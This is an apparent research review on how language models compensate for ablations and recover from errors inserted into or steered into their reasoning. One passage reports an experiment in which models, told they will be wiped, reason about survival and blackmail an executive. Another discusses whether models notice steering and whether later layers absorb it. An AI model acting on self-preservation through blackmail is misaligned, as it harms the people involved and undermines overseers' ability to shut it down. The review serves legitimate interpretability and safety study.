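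Some direct evidence comes from Rushing and Nanda, who added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's own input. The head's direct effect dropped, and it dropped further when they added three or five times the output, as one would expect if the output also carries a "done" signal. In GPT-2 Small, they also fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers read, skipping everything in between. The backups then moved the name themselves. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the backups normally receive it after the name movers have acted.

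Other findings fit iterative inference less well. Some heads strengthen their own output when it is fed back to them, and others both strengthen and counteract it. The network does not seem to compensate when previous-token or induction heads are ablated. Many known circuits also depend on particular heads working in a particular order, rather than on a series of interchangeable correctors. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, 2025) proposes that different depths do different work, with late layers assembling plausible predictions and the last layers suppressing irrelevant features. If so, iterative inference may describe the later layers better than the whole network.

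The main weakness of the hypothesis is that it predicts some compensation but not how much, or which heads will provide it. Patrawala and colleagues offer a more specific "propose-and-reject" idea, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, only one of which fits. They did find that the next layer opposes selectively. Among the strongest directions in a layer's output, it reversed some almost completely and amplified others by about half. But they did not test whether the reversed directions correspond to wrong candidates.

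### Natural dropout

None of this explains why training would favour compensation. Nobody ablates a model's layers in ordinary use, so the capacity to survive ablation seems to waste parameters. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout. They conjecture that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, might occasionally break a component. A network that tolerated such damage would do better during training, and the tolerance would remain afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and present no experiment for it.

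Testing this conjecture would require showing that components do break during training and that more breakage leads to more repair. Patrawala and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about how compensation develops. In the open model OLMo 7B, the opposition between neighbouring layers was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had appeared by 21%, and kept growing. Training therefore produces the opposition, but it would also do so if the opposition were useful for ordinary prediction. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models may lack the pattern because their design includes dropout. If so, randomly removing parts of a model during training discourages at least this form of compensation, which counts against the conjecture.

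If compensation is a by-product of layers correcting one another on ordinary text, then it isn't wasteful, and it helps after an ablation only by accident.

### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation experiment compares only the intact and damaged states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after the damage from one that was responding to the signal all along. Ahmad and colleagues varied the damage in steps to separate these cases. They conclude that compensation is a fixed coefficient already present in the intact model, and that ablation only makes it visible.

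In each of their four models, one or two core neurons carry about half of the verdict on whether a statement is true. Each statement has a partner that differs in one detail and has the opposite truth value. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement in question and a′ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast Δ = a′ − a, the researchers set the neuron to

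a(λ) = m − (λ/2)·Δ

The dose, λ, sets the neuron's value. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 its value is halfway between those for the two statements and carries no information about which is true. At λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement.

Any inserted value v corresponds to a dose, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Then m is 3, Δ is −4, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −1.5. Zeroing the neuron therefore inserts a stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement produces, rather than turning the signal off. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can be large when the two activations are close together, and its magnitude reached 5.1 for some pairs. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements has a roughly equal chance of causing no change or a full reversal.

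To measure a later neuron's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core neurons to dose λ and record the model's margin for the correct verdict.
2. Run the partner statement with its core neurons at the same dose, and record the later neuron's activation.
3. Return to the first statement, keep the core at dose λ, insert the recorded activation into the later neuron, and record the margin again.

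The later neuron's contribution, E(λ), is the first margin minus the second. It is positive if the neuron supports the correct verdict and negative if the neuron opposes it. Both margins come from a model with the same damage, so the harm done by the first intervention cancels out. E is a total effect, so it includes the neuron's influence through still later layers. Most earlier studies measured only direct contributions to the logits, which may be why nearly all the compensating parts they found were late in the network.

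The proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is how strongly the neuron's contribution depends on the core's signal, and "own" is its contribution when that signal is absent. Ahmad and colleagues call a neuron with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay. The table applies their fitted values to three neurons in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Neuron | own | γ | E at λ = 1 (normal) | E at λ = 0 (signal removed) | E at λ = −1 (signal reversed) |
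|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, no. 8773 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Layer 24, no. 4907 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Layer 24, no. 5072 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The neuron in layer 31 normally works against the correct verdict. Removing the core's signal halves the neuron's opposition, so the margin falls by 0.40 less than it would if the neuron had not responded. Someone comparing the intact and ablated models would count that 0.40 as repair. Some counterweights switch to supporting the correct verdict. One neuron in Gemma opposes it in the intact model, but when the core's signal is fully reversed, the neuron restores 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones.

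### How well the law holds

Of the 81 directions, 68 responded to the core, with slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. This test shows that the 68 directions depend on the core's signal, but not that the dependence is linear.

The researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at two held-out doses, λ = ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variation at the new doses, as measured by R². Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better, and so did a curve, so the true responses bend slightly. The results still support a smooth, roughly proportional response, but beyond λ = −1 the responses level off and the law no longer applies.

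The weights provide separate evidence that the coefficients exist before any ablation. For each later direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely its input weights align with what the core neuron writes. This alignment predicted which directions had larger slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. It does not predict the sign of the slope, and it predicts a direction's ordinary contribution just as well, so it cannot show that the weights encode γ in particular.

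They then tested the law on components that other researchers had chosen, the IOI heads of GPT-2 Small. They changed two of the three name movers by measured amounts and examined the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven of these, including five backups, followed the law with negative slopes. The copy suppression head in layer 10 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Another head had a curved response, which straightened when they also controlled the copy suppression head. The remaining two, both backups, showed no reliable response.

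Ahmad and colleagues present their law as a single explanation of self-repair, which earlier work had doubted existed. This claim goes further than their data, which cover one kind of question, answered in one token, and one circuit in a small model. They do show that much compensation is graded and begins when the damage is only partial.

### Why 4.5% and 30% can both be right

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether normalisation explained their results. For one prominent counterweight in each of three models, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution, and in half the cases it would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. Several of these neurons switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which rescaling by a positive factor cannot do.

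This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's 30%, for two reasons. First, the interventions differ. Deleting a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues replaced one meaningful activation with another, sometimes a larger one. This often increased the norm, so the final normalization shrank the remaining contributions.

The percentages also measure different things. The 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect on one logit, and most of it comes from rescaling the entire logit, which was 15 in the earlier example. The 4.5% is a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution to a margin, so only the rescaling of that neuron's own small contribution counts. A 2% boost to a logit of 15 is 0.30, but a 2% boost to a contribution of 0.79 is less than 0.02. The low figure shows that counterweights are not an artefact of normalisation,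 but it can't be used to estimate how much normalisation compensates for an ablated head.

### Can a standing response explain dormant backups?

A component whose coefficient is always active can still look like a backup that does nothing until its primary fails, because its contribution can be zero while its slope is not. In the table, neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing in the intact model because its own 0.10 and the core's effect of −0.09 nearly cancel, so ablating it there would barely change the verdict. If the core's signal disappears, the neuron contributes 0.10 and seems to have switched on, although the linear relationship between the core's signal and the neuron's contribution hasn't changed.

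The toy model of Gong and colleagues can be read in the same way. Its backup supplies nothing while the primary heads work and the full amount, w, once they are gone. If q is the share of the primary signal still present, then as q falls gradually from 1 to 0, the backup supplies (1 − q)·w, a straight line with intercept w and slope −w. When the primary heads are weakened by a tenth, the backup already supplies a tenth of w. A backup can therefore be completely dormant while the primary heads work and still be a standing response, provided that it starts to respond at the smallest weakening.

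They conflict only if the component doesn't respond to damage until the damage passes a threshold. McGrath and colleagues describe an extreme version in one of their toy models, where a later component adds nothing if the earlier signal is intact and replaces it completely if it is changed at all. The backups in GPT-2 Small, by contrast, contribute before any ablation, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't cover a component that has no slope in the intact model and activates only under ablation, and that their results don't rule out such components elsewhere. Finding one would require small doses close to λ = 1, and a search that doesn't pick candidates by the words they write.

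### Repair without detection

None of these mechanisms requires the model to have an internal representation of the damage. Normalisation divides by a smaller number, an erasing neuron has less to cancel, and a counterweight's output changes along a line already fixed by its weights. Even a backup that takes over the missing job may only be responding to a signal for that job that remains in the residual stream.

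A high rate of self-repair is therefore not evidence that a model can detect interference with its activations. It might be able to, but showing this would require something like an internal signal that appears under tampering and not under equally unusual text. The same passive responses should act on steering. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a steering vector may have to be strong partly because the next layer cancels some of the addition, and they found that this effect began to weaken once a layer's output exceeded about twice its normal size. If they are right, later layers could absorb a weak steering vector at every token without the model writing a correction such as "wait".

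## Experiments that insert errors into the written reasoning

When self-repair doesn't stop a steering vector from changing what the model writes, recovery depends partly on how the model responds to the bad text in its reasoning.

Researchers can isolate a model's response to written errors by prefilling an edited chain of thought, so that the text is the only source of disturbance. McKenzie and colleagues use such a prefill as a control in their steering experiments. The method leaves out steering that continues while the model rereads its mistake. A model that recovers well from edited text may therefore still fail to recover under steering, but one that cannot recover from the text alone would probably do no better with steering added.

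### Edits in the middle of a correct chain

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each model's own correct chain of thought at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, edited the text before the cut, and sampled eight continuations from the same model. This gave about 2.9 million continuations.

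Three of the seven edits were adversarial: they inserted a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic. Two added noise, one with a random paragraph from Wikipedia and the other with enough random characters to make the last step unreadable. The other two were meant to be harmless. Another model added a correct step in one and reworded the whole chain up to the cut in the other.

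Von Recum and colleagues counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered on nearly all problems after most edits. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did worst. It is one of the "R1 distilled" models, a group of small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Two of the strongest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, still recovered on more than 99% of problems after up to five successive wrong steps, with room to reason between them.

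The corrections were often explicit. When a paragraph about slavery was inserted into a problem about a two-digit number, the 14B R1 distilled model wrote that the text was about the Civil War and returned to the problem. It took longer to recover from an unrelated opening about bias in machine learning, continuing on that topic for a while before writing that it had gone off track.

Von Recum and colleagues also swapped models at the 30% point. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued edited chains from the 1.5B model, almost as often as with its own chains (99%). The 1.5B model recovered on 67% with QwQ's chains and 65% with its own. Recovery therefore depended far more on which model continued the chain than on the quality of the earlier reasoning.

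These rates are high partly because the researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved. This ensures that no model fails because a problem is beyond its ability, but it also makes the problems easy for the stronger models, which could start again from scratch at any point. A problem seems to have qualified if each model produced one correct chain, so some of the smallest model's failures may come from ordinary inconsistency rather than the inserted errors.

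### Doubt, style and length

To see how the models recovered, von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit expressed doubt. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences did. The share jumped after noise and hostile edits, rose less after a correct step from another model, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in continuations that reached the right answer.

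This is only a correlation, so the researchers also tried forcing doubt on the logic problems by adding "Wait" straight after the edit. This raised the share of problems recovered by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated opening at the 10% point, and by 7 to 11 percentage points when the same edit came later. For every other edit, the gain was about 3 percentage points or less. The models may have needed more help to question an unrelated opening because it reads like ordinary reasoning, while random characters already look wrong.

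Rewording had the opposite effect. It removed most of the hedging, leaving doubt in 6.8% of sentences, and the models continued in the new style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, although the rewording had introduced no error (the researchers compared 100 reworded chains with the originals by hand). Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery. The result fits that view, but the reworded chains also tended to be much shorter, so it's hard to tell whether the models missed errors because they expressed less doubt or because they did less work. A steering vector that makes a model sound more confident could conceivably also make its reasoning less reliable.

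Recovery also uses tokens. The table shows how much the chain's length changes relative to the original, excluding the inserted text, averaged over the nine models in two ways.

| Edit | Mean change in length | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +50% | +6% |
| Whole chain reworded | +28% | −37% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +229% | +158% |
| Random characters | +86% | +18% |
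| Wrong step | +58% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +64% | +20% |
| Unrelated opening | +96% | +35% |

Two models raise the means. After an inserted Wikipedia paragraph, the 1.5B model wrote 665% more and Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 625% more. But Phi also wrote 404% more after a harmless correct step, so most of its extra length can't come from dealing with an error. The comparison is with one earlier successful chain, and a fresh continuation of the unedited text would have been a better baseline. A typical model needed little extra text to recover from a wrong step, but a lot to recover from a long irrelevant passage. With a fixed token budget, a model that recovers slowly can run out of tokens before it reaches an answer.

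### Bad openings

Recovery looks much worse when the bad text comes before any of the model's own reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with four kinds of text: rambling with no content, reasoning about an entirely different question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question.

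They first showed the same texts to R1 distilled models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and asked whether each text was useful for answering the question. The larger models were almost perfect at spotting reasoning about a different question, but they tended to continue that reasoning when it was placed at the start of their own. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy when inserted this way, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Evidently, a model that can recognise bad reasoning when asked won't necessarily recognise it while continuing it.

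Larger models were not better at handling short distractions. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first 10% of an irrelevant reasoning chain, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern, with larger models doing no better or worse than smaller ones.

Yang and colleagues then read 30 failures of the 70B model after these short openings. In 28 of them, the model continued in the manner of the irrelevant text. The model also reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30, but it was checking details of the wrong problem. Counting "wait" would have made these chains look self-critical, which they were only in a narrow sense. Among 30 successes, the model noticed the wrong question during its reasoning in 16, returned to the right one only when writing its final response in 9, and got the answer by luck in 5.

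Instructing models to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question, but accuracy still recovered to at most about half its normal level.

The results differ from those of von Recum and colleagues probably because their models had at least a tenth of a correct solution to return to, and most of the edits changed a single step. The models in Yang and colleagues' study had only the question to return to, and the full-length texts continued to a final answer. Von Recum and colleagues object that such openings are unrealistic because they don't use the model's own reasoning.

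*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) avoids that objection by using openings that the models had written themselves. For each model, the experiment took ten problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, kept the first 15% of one failed attempt at each, and sampled 16 continuations. Accuracy was almost 20 percentage points lower than when the model started afresh on the same problems. Periodically giving each attempt short summaries of other attempts cut the gap for the 14B R1 distilled model from 19.9 points to 7.8, so models seem to have difficulty recovering partly because they don't come up with alternatives to a poor path.

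Training can also reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 38.3% when it had to continue from the first 30% of a misleading chain of thought. After training that started from failed attempts, one version's accuracy fell only from 52.9% to 49.6%. The trained models gained slightly less from correct openings, presumably because they had become more likely to abandon any opening they were given.

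*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines 484 wrong answers to maths problems from four models, and classifies 89% of them as early deviations that the model never escaped. The share was 93% for the smallest model and 80% for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest. Because the sample contains only wrong answers, it leaves out every chain in which the model went wrong early and then corrected itself, so the 89% does not measure how often models fail to recover from early errors.

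### Corrections that appear only in the answer

A reasoning model usually ends its chain of thought with a closing marker, then gives the user a short worked answer. In nine of the successes that Yang and colleagues read, the model recovered only in this answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that recovering this late is common after small arithmetic errors.

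In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote the first few steps of a solution, ending with a miscalculation, and these were placed at the start of the model's chain of thought. One problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text gave 3 + 4 as 6. The 32B R1-distilled model continued from there, calculated that ten eggs were left, and concluded that she earns $20. It then closed its reasoning and, without mentioning the discrepancy, wrote an answer in which 3 + 4 was 7, nine eggs were left, and she earned $18.

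On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, R1 distilled models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters reached the right answer without openly correcting the inserted error in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in their reasoning in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH500 problems, they corrected it silently in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B made open corrections more often, for 42.7% of the inserted errors on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. It silently corrected another 20% on GSM8K.

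Phan and colleagues tested two simple explanations for silent correction. The models might have memorised the answers to a public benchmark, or they might have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. To test the first, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and settings. To test the second, they hid the question so that only the faulty reasoning remained, or made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They also ended the reasoning right after the error, before the model could build on it. The table gives the rate of silent correction on GSM8K in each case.

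| Model | Standard test | New problems | Question hidden | Answer refers to reasoning | Reasoning closed after error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 49% | 12% | 12% | 81% |
| R1 distilled 8B | 55% | 69% | 41% | 32% | 67% |
| R1 distilled 14B | 77% | 71% | 62% | 55% | 78% |
| R1 distilled 32B | 74% | 72% | 67% | 63% | 80% |

The rewritten problems rule out memorised answers, but the evidence that the models aren't solving the problem again is weaker than Phan and colleagues suggest. Hiding the question shows that the models don't need it, although the inserted reasoning repeats much of its information. A model that reads "she eats 3 and uses 4 more, so 3 + 4 = 6" can recalculate the sum from those numbers and get 7, whether or not it had detected internally that the 6 was wrong. Phan and colleagues describe the behaviour as a hidden ability to detect errors, but routine recalculation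 while writing out the answer would produce most of the same results. Inserting an error that the model could not correct by recalculating from the surrounding text would be a better test.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts blunt false statements into the reasoning, such as a confident assertion of the wrong multiple-choice answer. Models corrected the inserted error in 27% of continuations. The paper distinguishes self-correction from "silent bypass", although both lead to the right answer. Accuracy after an edit can therefore be a poor measure of self-correction, because a model may also do well by not relying on the damaged text.

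### The models' own errors

Silent correction was much rarer when nobody had inserted an error. In ordinary runs, Phan and colleagues found a right answer after wrong reasoning on 1.9% of GSM8K problems for the 8B model and on at most 0.5% for the others. Wrong reasoning was uncommon in these runs, so the better comparison is the share of wrong chains that still ended in a right answer. On GSM8K, that share works out to about 5% to 11%, depending on the model. With inserted errors, it was over half for all three R1 distilled models.

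This gap calls for caution for two reasons. First, reasoning counts as correct here if the model made an error and openly fixed it, so the figures cover only errors that lasted to the end. Second, GPT-5 put simple slips into problems that the model could mostly solve, whereas a model's own surviving errors come from problems it finds hard. If the model misread a question while reasoning, it will probably misread it again in the answer.

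The source of the inserted text may also matter. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences from elsewhere with sentences the model might have written at that point. It used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other reasoning chains had effects close to zero on average. The researchers then sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and inserted those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely.

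In the blackmail scenario, models also ignored foreign sentences more often, with 25% to 28% having no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of resampled sentences. The pattern reversed on maths problems, where models ignored 32% of resampled sentences and only 9% of handwritten ones. The experiments with inserted errors mostly use text from another model, and their recovery rates may not apply to text that a steered model writes, which would be influenced by both the model's own habits and the steering vector.

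Another experiment by Macar and colleagues more closely resembles the situation after steering ends. They gave the 14B R1 distilled model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favours answer B. They picked 40 chains of thought in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the chain, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with increasingly long portions of the chain.

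The model chose the hinted answer more often when more of the chain was kept, even though the hint had been removed. The effect usually built up gradually across sentences that were each slightly slanted, but not wrong enough to make the model backtrack. "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in chains written with the hint. A mild steering vector could leave similar text in the chain, which would be harder to recover from than an unrelated paragraph about the Civil War.

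### Removed sentences that come back

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought is the textual counterpart of an ablation, and it has a similar problem. The model may write the same thing again a few sentences later. To measure this, Macar and colleagues defined a sentence's resilience by a repeated procedure:

1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and sample a new continuation.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the one removed.
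3. If the two are similar enough, cut just before the new sentence and sample again.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears. The resilience is the number of rounds that the content survived.

They then measured how much a sentence matters once its content is really gone:

importance(S) = KL(outcomes when the content of S never returns ‖ outcomes with S present)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions of outcomes are the same and grows as they differ more. The outcomes here are six kinds of response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

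In four reasoning models, statements about self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival") disappeared after one to four rounds of removal, and their absence hardly changed the outcome (KL of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more influence. The simpler measure, which removes a sentence once and ignores whether it returns, made all the categories look about equally important. It underrated the plans for much the same reason that ablating only the name mover heads in GPT-2 underrates those heads.

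The mechanisms are different, though. A backup head compensates within a single forward pass, while a deleted plan returns because the emails and earlier sentences that led to it are still in the context. The user's question also stays in the context, so it could bring a model back to its task after steering. In the same way, the remaining text could bring back a plan that someone had used steering to remove.

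### Internal signals for error and backtracking

If models do register errors, their activations should differ when they are about to correct one. Phan and colleagues looked for such a difference in 1,000 GSM8K training problems. For each problem they compared a run that silently corrected an inserted error with an undisturbed run, and defined a "critique vector" at a given layer as

v = average over problems of (h_recovered − h_undisturbed)

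where h is the mean activation over the tokens of the final answer. Multiplying v by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it favours. For the 32B R1 distilled model they included "Wait", "but" and "however", and for Qwen3-4B "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually".

They then steered with v during generation. With inserted errors on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% at a steering strength of +1 and fell to just above 50% at −1. On ProcessBench, where models have to find the first mistake in someone else's solution, adding v also raised accuracy on the faulty solutions by about 5%, and subtracting v lowered it. Steering with the input embedding of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

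Steering with a vector taken from harder problems could weaken error detection more than it could strengthen it. When Phan and colleagues derived v from MATH500 training problems, a strength of −1 cut the 32B model's accuracy on the hardest parts of ProcessBench by 20 points, while the best positive strength raised it by 5. On ordinary benchmarks without inserted errors, adding the original vector made little difference. The 32B model went from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of one problem out of 30.

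It's less clear what the vector represents. The runs used to compute it differ both in whether the reasoning contains an error and in whether the model corrected one. Phan and colleagues addressed this by training a new classifier on activations from recovered and unrecovered runs, all with inserted errors. On GSM8K, it separated the two groups with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.99. But the activations come from the final answer, after the outcome has started to show. Only a recovered answer contradicts the reasoning above it, so the classifier may be detecting that contradiction rather than whatever led to the correction. The steering results are better evidence that the vector has a causal role.

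DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has a related direction at layer 20, found by comparing pairs of partial chains that are identical except for one altered number. It becomes active at the altered number, before the model has written anything about it. In example chains, holding the direction at a high value made the model correct mistakes that weren't there, and holding it at a low value made the model continue without correcting real ones. The direction was also strongly active at some of the model's own errors that it never corrected. It seems to signal that an error has occurred, and whether the model acts on that signal seems to be determined later.

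In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on activations to predict whether a chain of thought was correct, and it reached an AUC of 0.95. The models' stated confidence differed little between wrong chains, where it averaged 4.55 out of 5, and correct ones, where it averaged 4.87. Steering with the classifier's signal did not fix the errors. Neither did prompting the models to correct themselves, using the classifier to choose among several attempts, or transplanting activations, which made the output incoherent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

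This seems to conflict with the critique vector results, but the two may be measuring different things. The classifier already had an AUC of 0.79 at the first reasoning step, when many of the errors presumably hadn't happened yet, so it is probably detecting partly how hard the problem is for the model. Steering along such a signal doesn't show the model how to solve the problem. An inserted slip like 3 + 4 = 6 is much easier to fix, because the model only has to recheck the step.

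Researchers can steer how often a model reconsiders its reasoning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o label the sentences in R1 distilled models' reasoning by type, including backtracking (dropping one approach for another) and expressions of uncertainty. For each type, they averaged the activations over its sentences and the token just before each one, then subtracted the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding the resulting vectors made the behaviours more frequent, and subtracting the vectors had the opposite effect. They measured how often the models backtracked, but not whether they did so at the right moments or got more answers right.

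In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked where the backtracking direction comes from. They ran the same reasoning texts through the 8B R1 distilled model and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek built it from. They computed a direction for each model from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and either one made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had this effect on the base model. Training for reasoning thus seems to have attached a new behaviour to an existing direction. The base model's direction also doesn't directly raise the logits of words like "wait", so it must work through later layers.

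This direction is only part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues found that it was active across much of the text, including places where the model did not backtrack, and that the model sometimes backtracked without it. Subtracting one such vector may therefore weaken backtracking without eliminating it.

Adding random noise to the activations as a baseline had a much smaller effect than the backtracking direction, but it still made "Wait" more frequent, and the output stayed coherent. Some of the doubt that a steered model expresses may therefore be a general reaction to disturbed activations, regardless of which concept the vector represents.

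## Experiments that steer a model off topic while it answers

McKenzie and colleagues gave five instruction-tuned models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or organise a closet, and boosted an unrelated SAE latent at every token of the answer. The steering therefore continued during any recovery, whereas prefill experiments remove the cause of an error before recovery starts. None of the five is a reasoning model, so any recovery had to happen in the answer itself.

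They chose the latents at random after two exclusions. For each question, they left out the 100 latents most active in the model's ordinary answer, because boosting one of those might not take the model off topic. Where labels were available, they also left out the more abstract half, because a concrete digression, such as Hawaiian tourism, is easier to recognise as a mistake than an abstract one, such as polite refusal. At the steering strengths they used, first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

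A separate judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts and scored how well each one answered the question. A new attempt began only where the response openly started over, with a phrase such as "Let me try again". A response counted as a successful recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first, by any margin.

In the probability example, the first attempt told the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward with eyes closed, and count how often they felt a "zap". It scored 0. After the restart, the model described real methods, such as counting the possible outcomes, and scored 75. The steering still had some effect, since the second attempt included an irrelevant mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

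### How often models restart

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts succeeded. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved their answers in fewer than 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 responses without steering, so the steering must have caused them.

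The effect also occurs without an SAE. When McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model with directions computed from its activations on random Wikipedia article titles, it restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 responses.

How often the model restarts its answer depends on the steering strength. A separate experiment tested ten strengths on either side of the usual one, using the same strength for every latent. Restarts and improvements both peaked slightly below the usual strength, at 2.7% and 1.0% of responses. With about 226 responses at each strength, those peaks amount to roughly six restarts and two improvements, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The general pattern still makes sense, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering garbles the correction too.

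The judge also missed any recovery without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure silent recovery with a second judge that rated responses for a shift from off-topic to on-topic text. They compared its ratings with a person's on 40 responses. Where the judge gave at least 8 out of 10 for recovery, the person gave an average of 3.3. Some of these responses had never gone off topic, and others were in a foreign language, which the judge counted as a sign of recovery. They therefore didn't use this judge for their results.

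The 3.8% therefore covers only open, successful restarts, and nobody knows the total rate of recovery. When researchers inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of R1-distilled models, the models corrected them silently far more often than openly. If something similar happens under steering, the smaller models may recover more often than their rates suggest.

### Restarts triggered by text alone

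A model could restart because it detects a disturbance in its activations, or only because it reads its own off-topic text. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled the same model, without steering, with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of its steered responses.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of runs, depending on the length of the prefill, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In comparable steered runs, the model restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Multiplying these rates gives successful restarts in roughly 7% to 13% of unsteered runs, but only 1% to 1.5% of steered ones.

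So the model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart. Steering causes the off-topic text and then seems to interfere with the recovery, making restarts rarer and less successful. The size of the difference is less certain, because the comparison needed long stretches of off-topic text and so excluded responses where the steered model had corrected itself early. This exclusion put the steered rate below the 7.4% of the main experiment. The researchers also report the steered rate only as a range across all lengths, not for each length.

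In at least 86% of cases, the model did not openly restart its answer, even without steering. It may have returned to the question without saying so in some of these cases, but the judge would not have counted that.

### Staying on topic after a restart

The on-topic text that follows a restart might be enough by itself to keep the model on topic while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation with 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted and improved. They compared three kinds of text, all written under steering, and scored each for relevance from 0 to 100:

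| Text scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered text with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Steered text after an on-topic prefix from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

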